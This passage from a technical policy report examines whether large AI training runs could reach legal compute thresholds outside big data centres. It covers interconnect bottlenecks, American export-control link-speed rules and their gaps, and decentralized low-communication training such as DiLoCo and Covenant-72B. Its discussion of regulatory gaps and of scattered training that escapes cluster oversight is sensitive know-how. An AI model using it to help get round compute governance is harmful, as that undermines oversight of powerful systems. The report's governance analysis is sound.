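| Work | Model and hardware | Training compute | Increase needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrogio and colleagues | 205,000 weights, physical devices | Under 10^14 FLOP | Over 100 billion-fold |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.07 billion parameters, partly optical | 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP | 650 million-fold |
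| Li, Wu and Chen | 8 billion parameters, add-ons only, simulated | 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP | 80 million-fold |
| Wu, Gokmen and colleagues | 123.5 million parameters, simulated | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 5 million-fold |

The American states' threshold is ten times higher still. Even the lowest limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 10^22 FLOP, is about 5,000 times the compute used in the largest simulated run. A single H100 could match that run's compute in an hour and a half.

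## Why large training runs need fast links between chips

A large training run needs many chips that exchange data throughout, regardless of how each chip does its arithmetic. The first transformer, in 2017, trained on eight GPUs for 12 hours. Meta used around 16,000 GPUs for about two months to train Llama 3 405B, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The main technical reason for putting the chips in one building is that they need fast links, and they would still need those links if they did more work per watt.

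### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, often millions of tokens, before adjusting the weights. Developers divide this work in four ways and usually combine several of them.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each group computes the gradients for its share, and the groups must then average their gradients before the next step so that every copy changes in the same way. They communicate only once per step, but they send a gradient value for every parameter.

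Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix among several chips. Each chip then has only part of every result, so the chips must combine their parts after every one or two matrix multiplications.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, and each group passes every token's intermediate results to the next. These results are small, but later groups sit idle until work reaches them. Developers therefore split the batch into pieces and send them one after another. With *p* groups and *m* pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. Eight groups that process a batch in one piece are idle for seven eighths of the time, but with 56 pieces this falls to a ninth.

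Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Different chips hold different "experts", which are alternative sets of weights within a layer, and each token's intermediate results travel to the chip holding the expert chosen for that token.

The training run for Falcon-180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters, combined three of these methods on 4,096 GPUs. It used 64 copies of the model, each divided into eight pipeline groups. Each group had eight chips, which split every matrix in that group between them. The table shows how much data each copy exchanged per step at 16-bit precision, calculated with formulas from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024).

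| Method | What the chips send | When | Traffic per copy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | 710 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of multiplications | After every one or two multiplications | 45 GB for each layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Intermediate results for each token | Between groups of layers | 23 GB |
| Expert parallelism | Intermediate results for each token | In every layer | Not used |

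A model of this size has dozens of layers, so tensor parallelism moves several terabytes per step. It is also the method most sensitive to delay. A chip took about a millisecond to do one of Falcon's matrix multiplications, while a signal needs about five milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Chips in different cities would spend most of their time waiting, no matter how much data the link could carry, so developers use tensor parallelism only over the fastest links, usually inside a server.

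### From eight seconds to nine hours

Data parallelism is the easiest method between distant sites because they have to communicate only once per step, but each exchange involves a lot of data. A model with 100 billion parameters has 200 gigabytes of gradients at 16 bits each. When *n* copies average a gradient, it takes at least *n* − 1 messages before any copy can have the complete sum, and another *n* − 1 to send it to the rest. Each copy therefore receives 2(*n* − 1)/*n* numbers per parameter on average, which is close to two when there are many copies. For this model, that is about 400 gigabytes, or 3,200 gigabits, per copy per step.

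Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connections can give each A100 about 2,400 gigabits per second in each direction. A typical data-centre network gives each H100 about 400 gigabits per second. An internet connection is thousands of times slower. The table's figures are based on one link per copy of the model and 500,000 steps, enough to train the model on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million.

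| Link | Gigabits per second | One synchronisation | All 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an A100 | 2,400 | 1.3 seconds | 8 days |
| Data-centre network, per H100 | 400 | 8 seconds | 46 days |
| Fast office connection | 1 | 53 minutes | 51 years |
| Ordinary internet connection | 0.1 | 9 hours | 500 years |

These times cover only communication. In practice, the gap is wider, because a copy of the model in a data centre occupies many chips, each with its own link, while a small site usually has one outside line for all its chips. If 64 H100s in a data centre share the job, they can synchronise in an eighth of a second.

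Epoch AI made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which took about 235,000 steps. With 32-bit gradients and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, synchronising after each step would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Under the same assumptions, the largest model that could synchronise within ten minutes would have 600 million parameters.

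The 5,000-year figure assumes the simplest method. Using 16-bit gradients would halve it, and low-communication training can reduce the traffic far more. But the figure also assumes that every home computer could hold a complete copy of the model, which is too optimistic.

Larger batches would also mean fewer synchronisations. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, but the benefit shrinks beyond what researchers call the critical batch size. In the approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a step at that size makes 50 per cent of the progress that a step with an infinitely large batch would make. A step with a batch four times as large makes 80 per cent of that progress, so the developer does four times the computing per step for only 1.6 times the progress.

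### What faster chips leave unchanged

Suppose 75 H100s train the 100-billion-parameter model at 40 per cent of their top speed. They need about 80 seconds to compute each step, and then 8 seconds to synchronise over the data-centre network. If their arithmetic became *s* times faster but the network stayed the same, the run would speed up by a factor of

(80 + 8) / (80/*s* + 8).

With chips 100 times faster, a step takes 0.8 + 8 = 8.8 seconds instead of 88, so the run is only ten times faster. The chips now spend 91 per cent of their time waiting, and even infinitely fast chips would make the run only 11 times faster than with the original chips.

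Well-designed systems send data while the chips are still computing, so a step takes only as long as the slower of the two tasks. Even with this overlap, faster links still cut the step from 80 seconds to 8.

Faster chips barely speed up training when the chips are linked by an ordinary internet connection. Each step takes 80 seconds of computing and about 32,000 seconds of communication, so chips that compute a hundred times faster shorten it by only about 0.25%. A project with scattered hardware gains much more from better links, or from sending less data, than from better chips.

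This imbalance has already appeared in hardware. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, Nvidia's standard eight-chip server became 3.2 times faster at arithmetic between the A100 and the H100, but its network links became only twice as fast. They calculate that the largest training run that H100s can handle efficiently is therefore slightly smaller than it was for A100s.

### When a run fits in one machine

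Better chips can also reduce the need for fast links, because a developer needs fewer chips and so trains fewer copies of the model at once. At first this does little to reduce the traffic for each copy. In the example, each copy's traffic is 400 gigabytes per step with many copies, 300 with four and 200 with two. With a single copy there is nothing to average, and if that copy fits inside one machine, the run needs no outside link.

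The machine needs enough memory as well as enough speed. Training with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The 16-bit weight and its gradient take two bytes each. The other 12 hold the optimiser state, which consists of a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients. A 100-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, plus room for intermediate results.

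The table shows the largest model that fits in each of three machines, ignoring intermediate results, and how long each machine, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, would take to reach the European Union's threshold. The second machine is hypothetical. The third is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision.

| Machine | Memory | Largest model | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
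|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 40 billion parameters | 99 years |
| The same server with arithmetic 100 times faster | 640 GB | 40 billion parameters | 1 year |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | About 20 TB | Over 1 trillion parameters | 4.4 years |

The hypothetical server is fast enough but has too little memory. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run of 10^25 FLOP should produce a model with about 290 billion parameters, which needs 4.6 terabytes of memory. The owner could instead use the same compute to train a 40-billion-parameter model on 42 trillion tokens, but that model would be less capable.

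A chip with much faster arithmetic would also need much faster memory. An H100 multiplies numbers much faster than it can read them from memory, so at 8-bit precision it reaches full speed only when multiplying matrices of about 900 by 900 or larger. If its arithmetic became 100 times faster and its memory speed stayed the same, the matrices would have to be at least about 90,000 by 90,000, which is larger than the weight matrices in Falcon-180B.

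The GB300 rack has the reverse problem, with plenty of memory but too little speed. If computation per watt keeps growing by 40 per cent a year, a rack built about four and a half years from now with the same power supply could finish the run in a year. For a run at the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the rack would have to be built about 11 years from now. Slow internet connections would then no longer prevent such a run outside a large data centre. But even today's rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s, far above the limit of 16 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

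### How large a run can get

Even inside a data centre, the links between chips eventually limit how large a training run can be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month run could become before its chips fell below 80 per cent of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain. For H100 servers on an ordinary data-centre network, the limit was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a model that uses all its weights for every token, and about 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The lower figure is about 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

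Beyond that point, adding chips still speeds up training, but each one contributes less. A firmer limit comes from latency, the delay before a message or a calculation can finish, however small it is. Suppose a model has *N* parameters and *L* layers, and trains on 20*N* tokens in batches of *B*. It needs 20*N*/*B* steps. Each step involves two multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, one after another, and each takes at least a time *t*. All of this must fit into the training time *T*:

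(20*N*/*B*) × 4*L* × *t* ≤ *T*, so *N* ≤ *TB*/(80*Lt*).

A three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 microseconds could train a 120-layer model with at most about 400 trillion parameters, no matter how many chips it used. Training that model would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

By the same formula, if every multiplication had to wait 10 milliseconds for a message from another city, the limit would fall to about 360 billion parameters and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, barely above the European threshold. Data parallelism avoids this because it waits on the network only twice per batch. Latency is therefore a much smaller problem for scattered sites than low bandwidth.

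Better hardware could raise the efficient limit. Connecting all the H100s in a cluster at NVLink speed would raise it to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and cutting every latency tenfold would raise it to 10^29 FLOP. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10^31 FLOP. However, Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware measure.

Batch size matters more and is the main reason to doubt the original estimate. In the simple version of the model, the limit rises with the square of the batch size. A study by Zhang and colleagues, published days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's, found that developers could enlarge batches faster than the model assumed. When Epoch AI included that result, its estimate of the efficient limit rose from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's batches were already about 16 times the 4 million tokens in the simple calculation.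 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simpler formulas could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Cost may stop developers before these limits do. A run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than $1 trillion at September 2024 rental prices. All these limits are also far above the legal thresholds, since even 2 × 10^28 FLOP is 2,000 times the European threshold. The limits give the largest developers a strong reason to pack chips closely, but they don't prevent much smaller runs elsewhere.

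### Link speed in American export rules

For a year, American export rules used link speed to help decide which chips to restrict. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions. The first was that its connections to chips other than volatile memory carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The second was that its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, was at least 4,800. The A100 just met both, with links of 600 gigabytes per second and a product of about 5,000.

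The rule explicitly covered analog chips, and its notes listed in-memory processors, memristors (devices whose resistance stores a value) and analog non-volatile weights. It multiplied an analog chip's speed by 8, whatever the chip's real precision, so the chip had to perform 600 trillion operations per second to reach 4,800. The fixed multiplier avoided the argument about precision that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would probably cause. But the 600-gigabyte condition applied to analog chips too, so a fast one with slow links would have been exempt.

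Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800, a version of the A100 made for Chinese customers, with links that run at 400 gigabytes per second. In the worked example, the slower links would lengthen a synchronisation inside a server from 1.3 seconds to 2, a small change compared with 80 seconds of computing. A chip could therefore fall below the legal limit and still be very useful for training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reached a similar conclusion in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explaining that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. It replaced the old test with one based on total processing performance and performance density, which is roughly performance per square millimetre of silicon. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a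 density of 5.92 or more. The density condition stops buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. The new thresholds omit the link test, and a bureau press release confirms its removal, although one reply to a commenter in the document suggests that it survived.

The change may have created a gap for analog hardware. The bureau says the new thresholds apply to chips with "one or more digital processing units", which seems to exclude a purely analog chip. An older entry on the control list covers "neural computers", defined as devices whose hardware can change the weights and number of their connections in response to earlier data. This definition fits an analog chip built for training better than one that only runs a finished model. Most practical analog designs also contain digital processors, but the digital part alone might score well below the thresholds.

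Officials can still use link speed to restrict a particular chip, even though the general test they adopted in 2023 does not include it. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had notified it that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier rules. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the government had signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all.

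The 2023 document retains a separate licensing entry for equipment that joins computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes (16 gigabits) per second each. The entry exempts passive cabling, connections inside a computer and network access controllers, so it doesn't cover every part of a cluster's network.

### Link speed in cluster reporting

The cluster-reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order covered only clusters with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed quarterly reports to put the order into practice. The proposal raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second (Mayer Brown, 2024) and kept the capacity threshold at 10^20 operations per second. It applied to machines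 "transitively connected" by such a network, so two machines could belong to the same cluster without a direct link. The order was rescinded in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the proposal.

The higher figure would have been a poor way to distinguish training clusters from other computers. At 300 gigabits per second, the 100-billion-parameter model synchronises in about 11 seconds instead of 8, which makes each step only 3 per cent longer. At 100 gigabits per second, the step is 27 per cent longer. If the chips compute and communicate at the same time, neither speed slows training. The capacity test would have mattered more, because a site with enough chips to meet it is easy to notice however fast its links are.

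The training thresholds now in force in the European Union and the American states don't depend on how chips are linked. A run of 10^25 FLOP counts toward the European threshold whether it takes place in one data hall or in a hundred offices. This makes the thresholds harder to avoid by redesigning a network.

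## Training over slow links

A developer with slow links between sites can still train a large model if the sites exchange much less data. In low-communication training, groups of chips train separately for long stretches, compress the data they send, or both. Reaching the same quality usually takes more compute, and the extra compute needed grows with the number of sites. Even so, research teams have used these methods to train models with up to 72 billion parameters over the internet, mostly on data-centre chips.

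### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the method on which many later systems build. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for *H* steps, using an ordinary optimiser.
3. The sites work out how far each weight has moved since the start of the round, and average these changes.
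4. An "outer" optimiser applies the average change to the shared weights, and every site loads the result.

Suppose a weight starts a round at 0.50, and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52. The average change is +0.04, so plain averaging would give 0.54. DiLoCo's outer optimiser adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been rising for several rounds moves further. In the 2023 experiments, this worked much better than plain averaging.

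In the main experiment, eight sites synchronised every 500 steps and trained a 150-million-parameter model to a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 that ordinary training reached with the same compute and data. Ordinary training could reach 14.72 by taking eight times as many small steps, but this would take eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

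For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, synchronising after each of 500,000 steps over a 1-gigabit link would take 51 years. Synchronising every 500 steps would take 37 days, because the sites would need only 1,000 exchanges. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 16 would cut that to about nine days. However, the largest model in the 2023 experiments had 400 million parameters, and later runs with bigger models have synchronised more often.

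*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reproduced the main results and trained a larger model across three countries on two continents. The chips spent 90 to 95 per cent of the time computing. But in short runs, training across eight sites took more compute than ordinary training to reach the same quality.

### Staggered and compressed updates

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but each synchronisation still sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the sites synchronise a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule, which spreads out the traffic. Each site keeps training while it waits for the averaged layers, then blends them with its own newer values. The sites also send each change as a 4-bit number but add the changes up at full precision.

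In simulations, chips stayed busy 95 per cent of the time over links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, even when training a model with 100 billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism needed about 300 gigabits per second. The actual training experiments used two sites and models with up to 4 billion parameters.

These techniques may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested overlapping training with communication without the staggered schedule. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became unstable, and training failed after about 900 steps. With the settings from the 2025 paper, training failed after about 500 steps.

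Sites can compress further by sending only the largest changes. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest in each. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. An update for the whole model shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2, and the sites sent one only every 30 steps.

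Discarding all the smaller changes would lose useful information, so each site keeps a running record of what it hasn't sent. This is called error feedback. After each round the record becomes

*e*′ = 0.95*e* + Δ − *s*,

where *e* is the old record, Δ the new change and *s* the amount sent. Suppose a weight changes by 0.3 every round, and a change must reach 1 to be among the largest in its block. The accumulated amount grows from 0.3 to 0.585, 0.856 and then 1.113, so the site sends it in the fourth round. Small changes that keep pointing the same way get through eventually, while random ones mostly cancel out.

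Covenant's scheme is limited because every participant downloads the compressed updates of all the others. With about 150 participants, each would have to download roughly as much data as one uncompressed update.

### Sites that don't wait for each other

In the original DiLoCo, the slowest site holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets each site train at its own speed and exchange pieces of the model with a central synchroniser. The synchroniser can proceed with an update from a single site, but it waits briefly for others when there is time to spare. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

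The brief wait matters a great deal. In a test with two generations of Google's TPU chips, the slowest sites ran 18 per cent slower than the fastest before the researchers added further variation.

| How the synchroniser worked | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited for all eight sites | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceeded with any one site | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
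| Proceeded with one, after a brief wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens across eight groups of chips averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Models with up to 9 billion parameters also performed about as well as those trained the ordinary way. The paper's best-known figures, for clusters of more than a million chips, come from simulated failures, while the physical experiments used thousands of chips.

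This design suits a company that owns several data centres, because every site depends on one synchroniser. It also makes older chips more useful, since they can join a run without slowing down newer ones.

### Getting around the memory limit

Every site in DiLoCo has to hold a full copy of the model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 terabytes, most of the memory in a server with eight B200s. DiLoCo also stores the last shared weights and the outer optimiser's momentum. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues calculate that this raises the memory needed for weights and optimiser data by two thirds, though a site can keep most of the extra data in cheaper memory. Even without this extra data, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take nearly 11 terabytes at every site.

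A mixture-of-experts model is one way around the limit. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had each machine train only some of the experts. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way on 16 separate 48-gigabyte GPUs.

Pipeline parallelism removes the limit more completely, because each machine holds only a few layers, but the intermediate results must then cross slow links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pluralis built to compress these results. Its 8.6-billion-parameter model represents each token by 5,120 numbers between layers. Uncompressed, the results for a 4,096-token passage total 671 megabits and take 3.4 seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

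Pluralis designed the model so that the part of each list that has to be sent can vary in only about 51 directions. For a simple case with two numbers, suppose every list is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). The sender can then transmit (3, 4) as the single number 5, and the receiver can rebuild it exactly. In general, if *x* is the list and the columns of *U* are the permitted directions, the sender transmits *xU* and the receiver calculates

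(*xU*)*U*ᵀ = *x*.

This shrinks the traffic about a hundredfold, so the passage takes about 0.03 seconds. Pluralis calls the compression lossless, which is true of the transmission. Any loss would be in the model, which can represent fewer functions than an unrestricted one. Avraham and colleagues found no harm to training in tests of models with around a billion parameters, but nobody has shown that this holds at frontier scale.

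Several machines hold copies of the same layers and keep those copies roughly the same by averaging a small fraction of the weights in the background. Other computers route the text through whichever machines are fastest and skip those that have failed.

### How much efficiency is lost

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) used DiLoCo to train models of nine sizes across different numbers of sites, which synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with ordinary training on the same data. The last column gives the estimated extra compute eight sites would need to match the loss from ordinary training.

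| Parameters | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites | Compute needed with eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 times |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | Unknown |

The estimates in the last column follow from the paper's scaling law for ordinary training, in which loss is proportional to *N*^−0.095 for a model with *N* parameters. Compute grows as *N*², because larger models also train on more data, so loss is proportional to *C*^−0.048. Removing a 1.1 per cent excess in loss therefore takes about 1.011^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.25 times the compute.

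With a single site, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at every size, apparently because the outer momentum helps even when there is nothing to average. Adding sites makes the result worse. Epoch AI estimates from these experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

Epoch AI extends this to 10,000 sites by assuming that every further eightfold increase has the same effect. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the penalty would be 1.5^4.43, or about sixfold. But 10,000 is more than a thousand times the number of sites Charles and colleagues tested. The estimate could be too pessimistic for large models, since the penalty shrank as models grew. But in Douillard and colleagues' 2023 experiments, going from eight sites to 64 took eight times the compute and data and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Some of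 that waste would occur in a data centre too, because very large batches help little with any method.

### Why larger models suffer less

Larger models seem to tolerate averaging better, possibly because the changes that different sites make interfere with one another less when there are more parameters.

Larger models can also make better use of a slow link. In a pipeline, doubling the length of the lists doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so each machine needs half the bandwidth for the same amount of computing. According to Avraham and colleagues, the delay on each connection also matters less, because each machine spends longer computing between messages.

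For methods that copy the whole model to every site, this advantage can disappear. Suppose a developer trains a model *n* times larger in the same number of days. The run needs about *n*² times the computing power, so each round of computing gets shorter, by a factor of about *n*^0.7 in Epoch AI's estimate. But each synchronisation takes *n* times as long. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the sites trained for 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7. The two times would be equal when

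38/*n*^0.7 = 7*n*,

which gives *n* ≈ 2.7. For a larger model than that, the chips would have to wait even if they trained during the whole synchronisation, unless the developer compressed the updates further or synchronised less often.

### The runs so far

The table shows the main pretraining runs over the internet, with compute calculated at six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Result |
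|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus the company's own | Loss close to that of a centralised run |
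| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five data centres | Stopped after about two days |

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) calls its model the first of its size to be trained globally. Companies and individuals around the world supplied the chips. The sites synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit updates. The model scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, against 41.7 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which had used only about 40 per cent more compute.

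Covenant-72B compares better with models from data centres. LLM360's K2, a conventionally trained model, used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B. K2 scored 65.5 per cent on MMLU, below Covenant-72B's 67.1, but did better on four of the other six tests. This suggests that low-communication training did not greatly harm performance, but the models were trained on different data, and better data could hide a loss of efficiency. When Covenant-72B's progress stalled late in training, the team reduced the outer optimiser's step size by about a third.

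Other runs have gone worse. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

Orion-100B tested a system for splitting a model among single GPUs. Cruz, whose company built the system, says that during its training phases it ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of equivalent chips in one place. But the run used only 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to train a model of that size. The team also did not compress the weight updates, because nobody had studied how that would interact with the compression between layers.

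0G Labs, a blockchain company, has claimed a model with 107 billion parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025), the paper behind the claim, reports a method that can pretrain a model of that size over a 1-gigabit network and speeds up training 357-fold. That speed-up only makes sense relative to conventional training over a similarly slow network, since no method could outrun a data centre by that much over such a link. A full run at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as Covenant-72B. That would easily have been the largest decentralised run of its time, yet Epoch AI didn't include it among the largest six months later. The paper is evidence that the method can handle a model of that size, but the claim shouldn't be taken to mean that one was fully trained.

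### Consumer hardware

INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B all used data-centre chips. Cruz puts the rent for one Covenant participant's server at about $50 an hour, so few people could afford to join the run even though it was open to anyone.

Pluralis-8B is closer to training on home computers. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the system kept working. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a centralised H100 system. Most of the contributed machines had consumer GPUs, but the company's own hardware supplied most of the computing power in the dashboard snapshot mentioned earlier. Nineteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could have done the same work in the same time.

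Pluralis's earlier 7.5-billion-parameter run drew more than 1,700 GPUs and depended more heavily on consumer hardware. Some connections were as slow as 80 megabits per second, and the company reports that some machines could average their updates with only a tenth of their peers. The run covered 36.6 billion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 could perform that much computation in about seven weeks. The GPUs weren't all connected at once, so the comparison understates what 1,700 of them could do with steady participation, but it shows that the number of machines in a network can be a poor guide to its useful output.

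### Who controls these networks

Covenant and Pluralis let strangers contribute, but their systems still had central points of control. In Covenant's network, a validator tested how much each participant's update improved the model on small samples of data, then chose which updates to use. It also compared the improvement on each participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helped it catch copied work.

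Pluralis used a single admission service to check each machine's hardware and software and assign it a part of the model. The service issued short-lived credentials, so the company could remove a machine by refusing to renew them. No contributor held the complete model, but Pluralis saved copies of it.

A regulator could therefore have questioned or stopped the organisers of such a run. The run was also easy to notice, since its public dashboard showed how many machines were taking part and where they were. Later systems may rely less on the organisers. In a September 2026 test, Pluralis had machines pass intermediate results directly to one another instead of through central computers.

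### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because most of the machines only have to run the model. For each problem, the system collects and scores a group of attempted answers before it adjusts the weights. The machines that generate these answers download the current weights and send back text, and they don't need to communicate with each other.

The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which takes about nine minutes to download over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. An answer of 10,000 tokens sent back is only about 40 kilobytes. The machines can keep working during the download, because training still works if the answers come from a version of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI says two to five updates is common.

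*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a network that anyone could join. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and those generating answers used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. One reason was that the system discarded groups of answers it couldn't learn from, such as when all the answers to a problem were wrong and none was better than the others.

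The machines that generate answers also need much less memory, since they only run the model. Adjusting the weights still takes a training cluster, but it can be a small part of the total. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, so it avoided pretraining, which would have been the hardest part to distribute. Prime Intellect, which ran the project, returned to a centralised cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

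### The remaining gap

Covenant-72B, the largest demonstrated run, used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. It would have needed 21 times the compute it used to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 210 times to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26.

At the rate each participant in Covenant's network achieved, about 77 participants could reach the European threshold in a year, and about 770 could reach the American one. Each would need a server equivalent to about 18 H100s, just above the registration limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

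If Epoch AI's rule holds, a model trained across 77 sites would need about 2.3 times as much compute as a conventional one to perform equally well, and a model trained across 770 sites would need about 3.7 times as much. Because the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations rather than on results, a run spread across many sites would reach them with a less capable model than a run in a data centre would.

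Nobody has tested either number of sites with a large model. Covenant-72B averaged 17 participants, and the 64-site experiment used a model with 150 million parameters. Charles and colleagues took systematic measurements with up to eight sites for models of 2.4 billion parameters and up to four for models of 10 billion.

Epoch AI's argument that frontier-scale training is technically feasible depends on combining methods. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it calculates that using 4-bit updates and sending only a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times larger, trained with 64 times the compute. Training during synchronisation could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these methods would bring a run to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but less than a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which is seven times the size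 of INTELLECT-1 and was trained with eight times the compute, has since confirmed part of this. Going further would require heavier compression or less frequent synchronisation, and the failed tests in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* show that developers can't assume the methods will work in every combination.

The companies with enough hardware to test these extrapolations are turning to dedicated links instead. Google intends to use its Virgo network to run a campus of data centres as a single system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (November 2026).

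## Running capable models outside data centres

Running a trained model takes far less coordination than training one, because the weights don't change and copies answering different requests don't need to exchange data. A thousand machines in different towns can serve a thousand users as well as they could in one building, and each user's connection carries only text.

Network connections matter when a model is too big for one machine. Suppose an owner divides the layers among four machines, each of which passes a list of intermediate results to the next for every token. A list of 5,120 numbers, the length in Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model, takes up about 10 kilobytes. Sending 100 of these lists per second, one for each token, requires 8 megabits per second, which most home connections can carry. Delay is a bigger problem, because the model can't start on a token until it has finished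 the one before. If each of the four hops takes 10 milliseconds, the machines can produce at most 25 tokens per second for one user.

Owners therefore prefer to fit a model into one machine. The machine's memory capacity then determines which models they can run, and its memory bandwidth determines how fast those models run.

### A 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card

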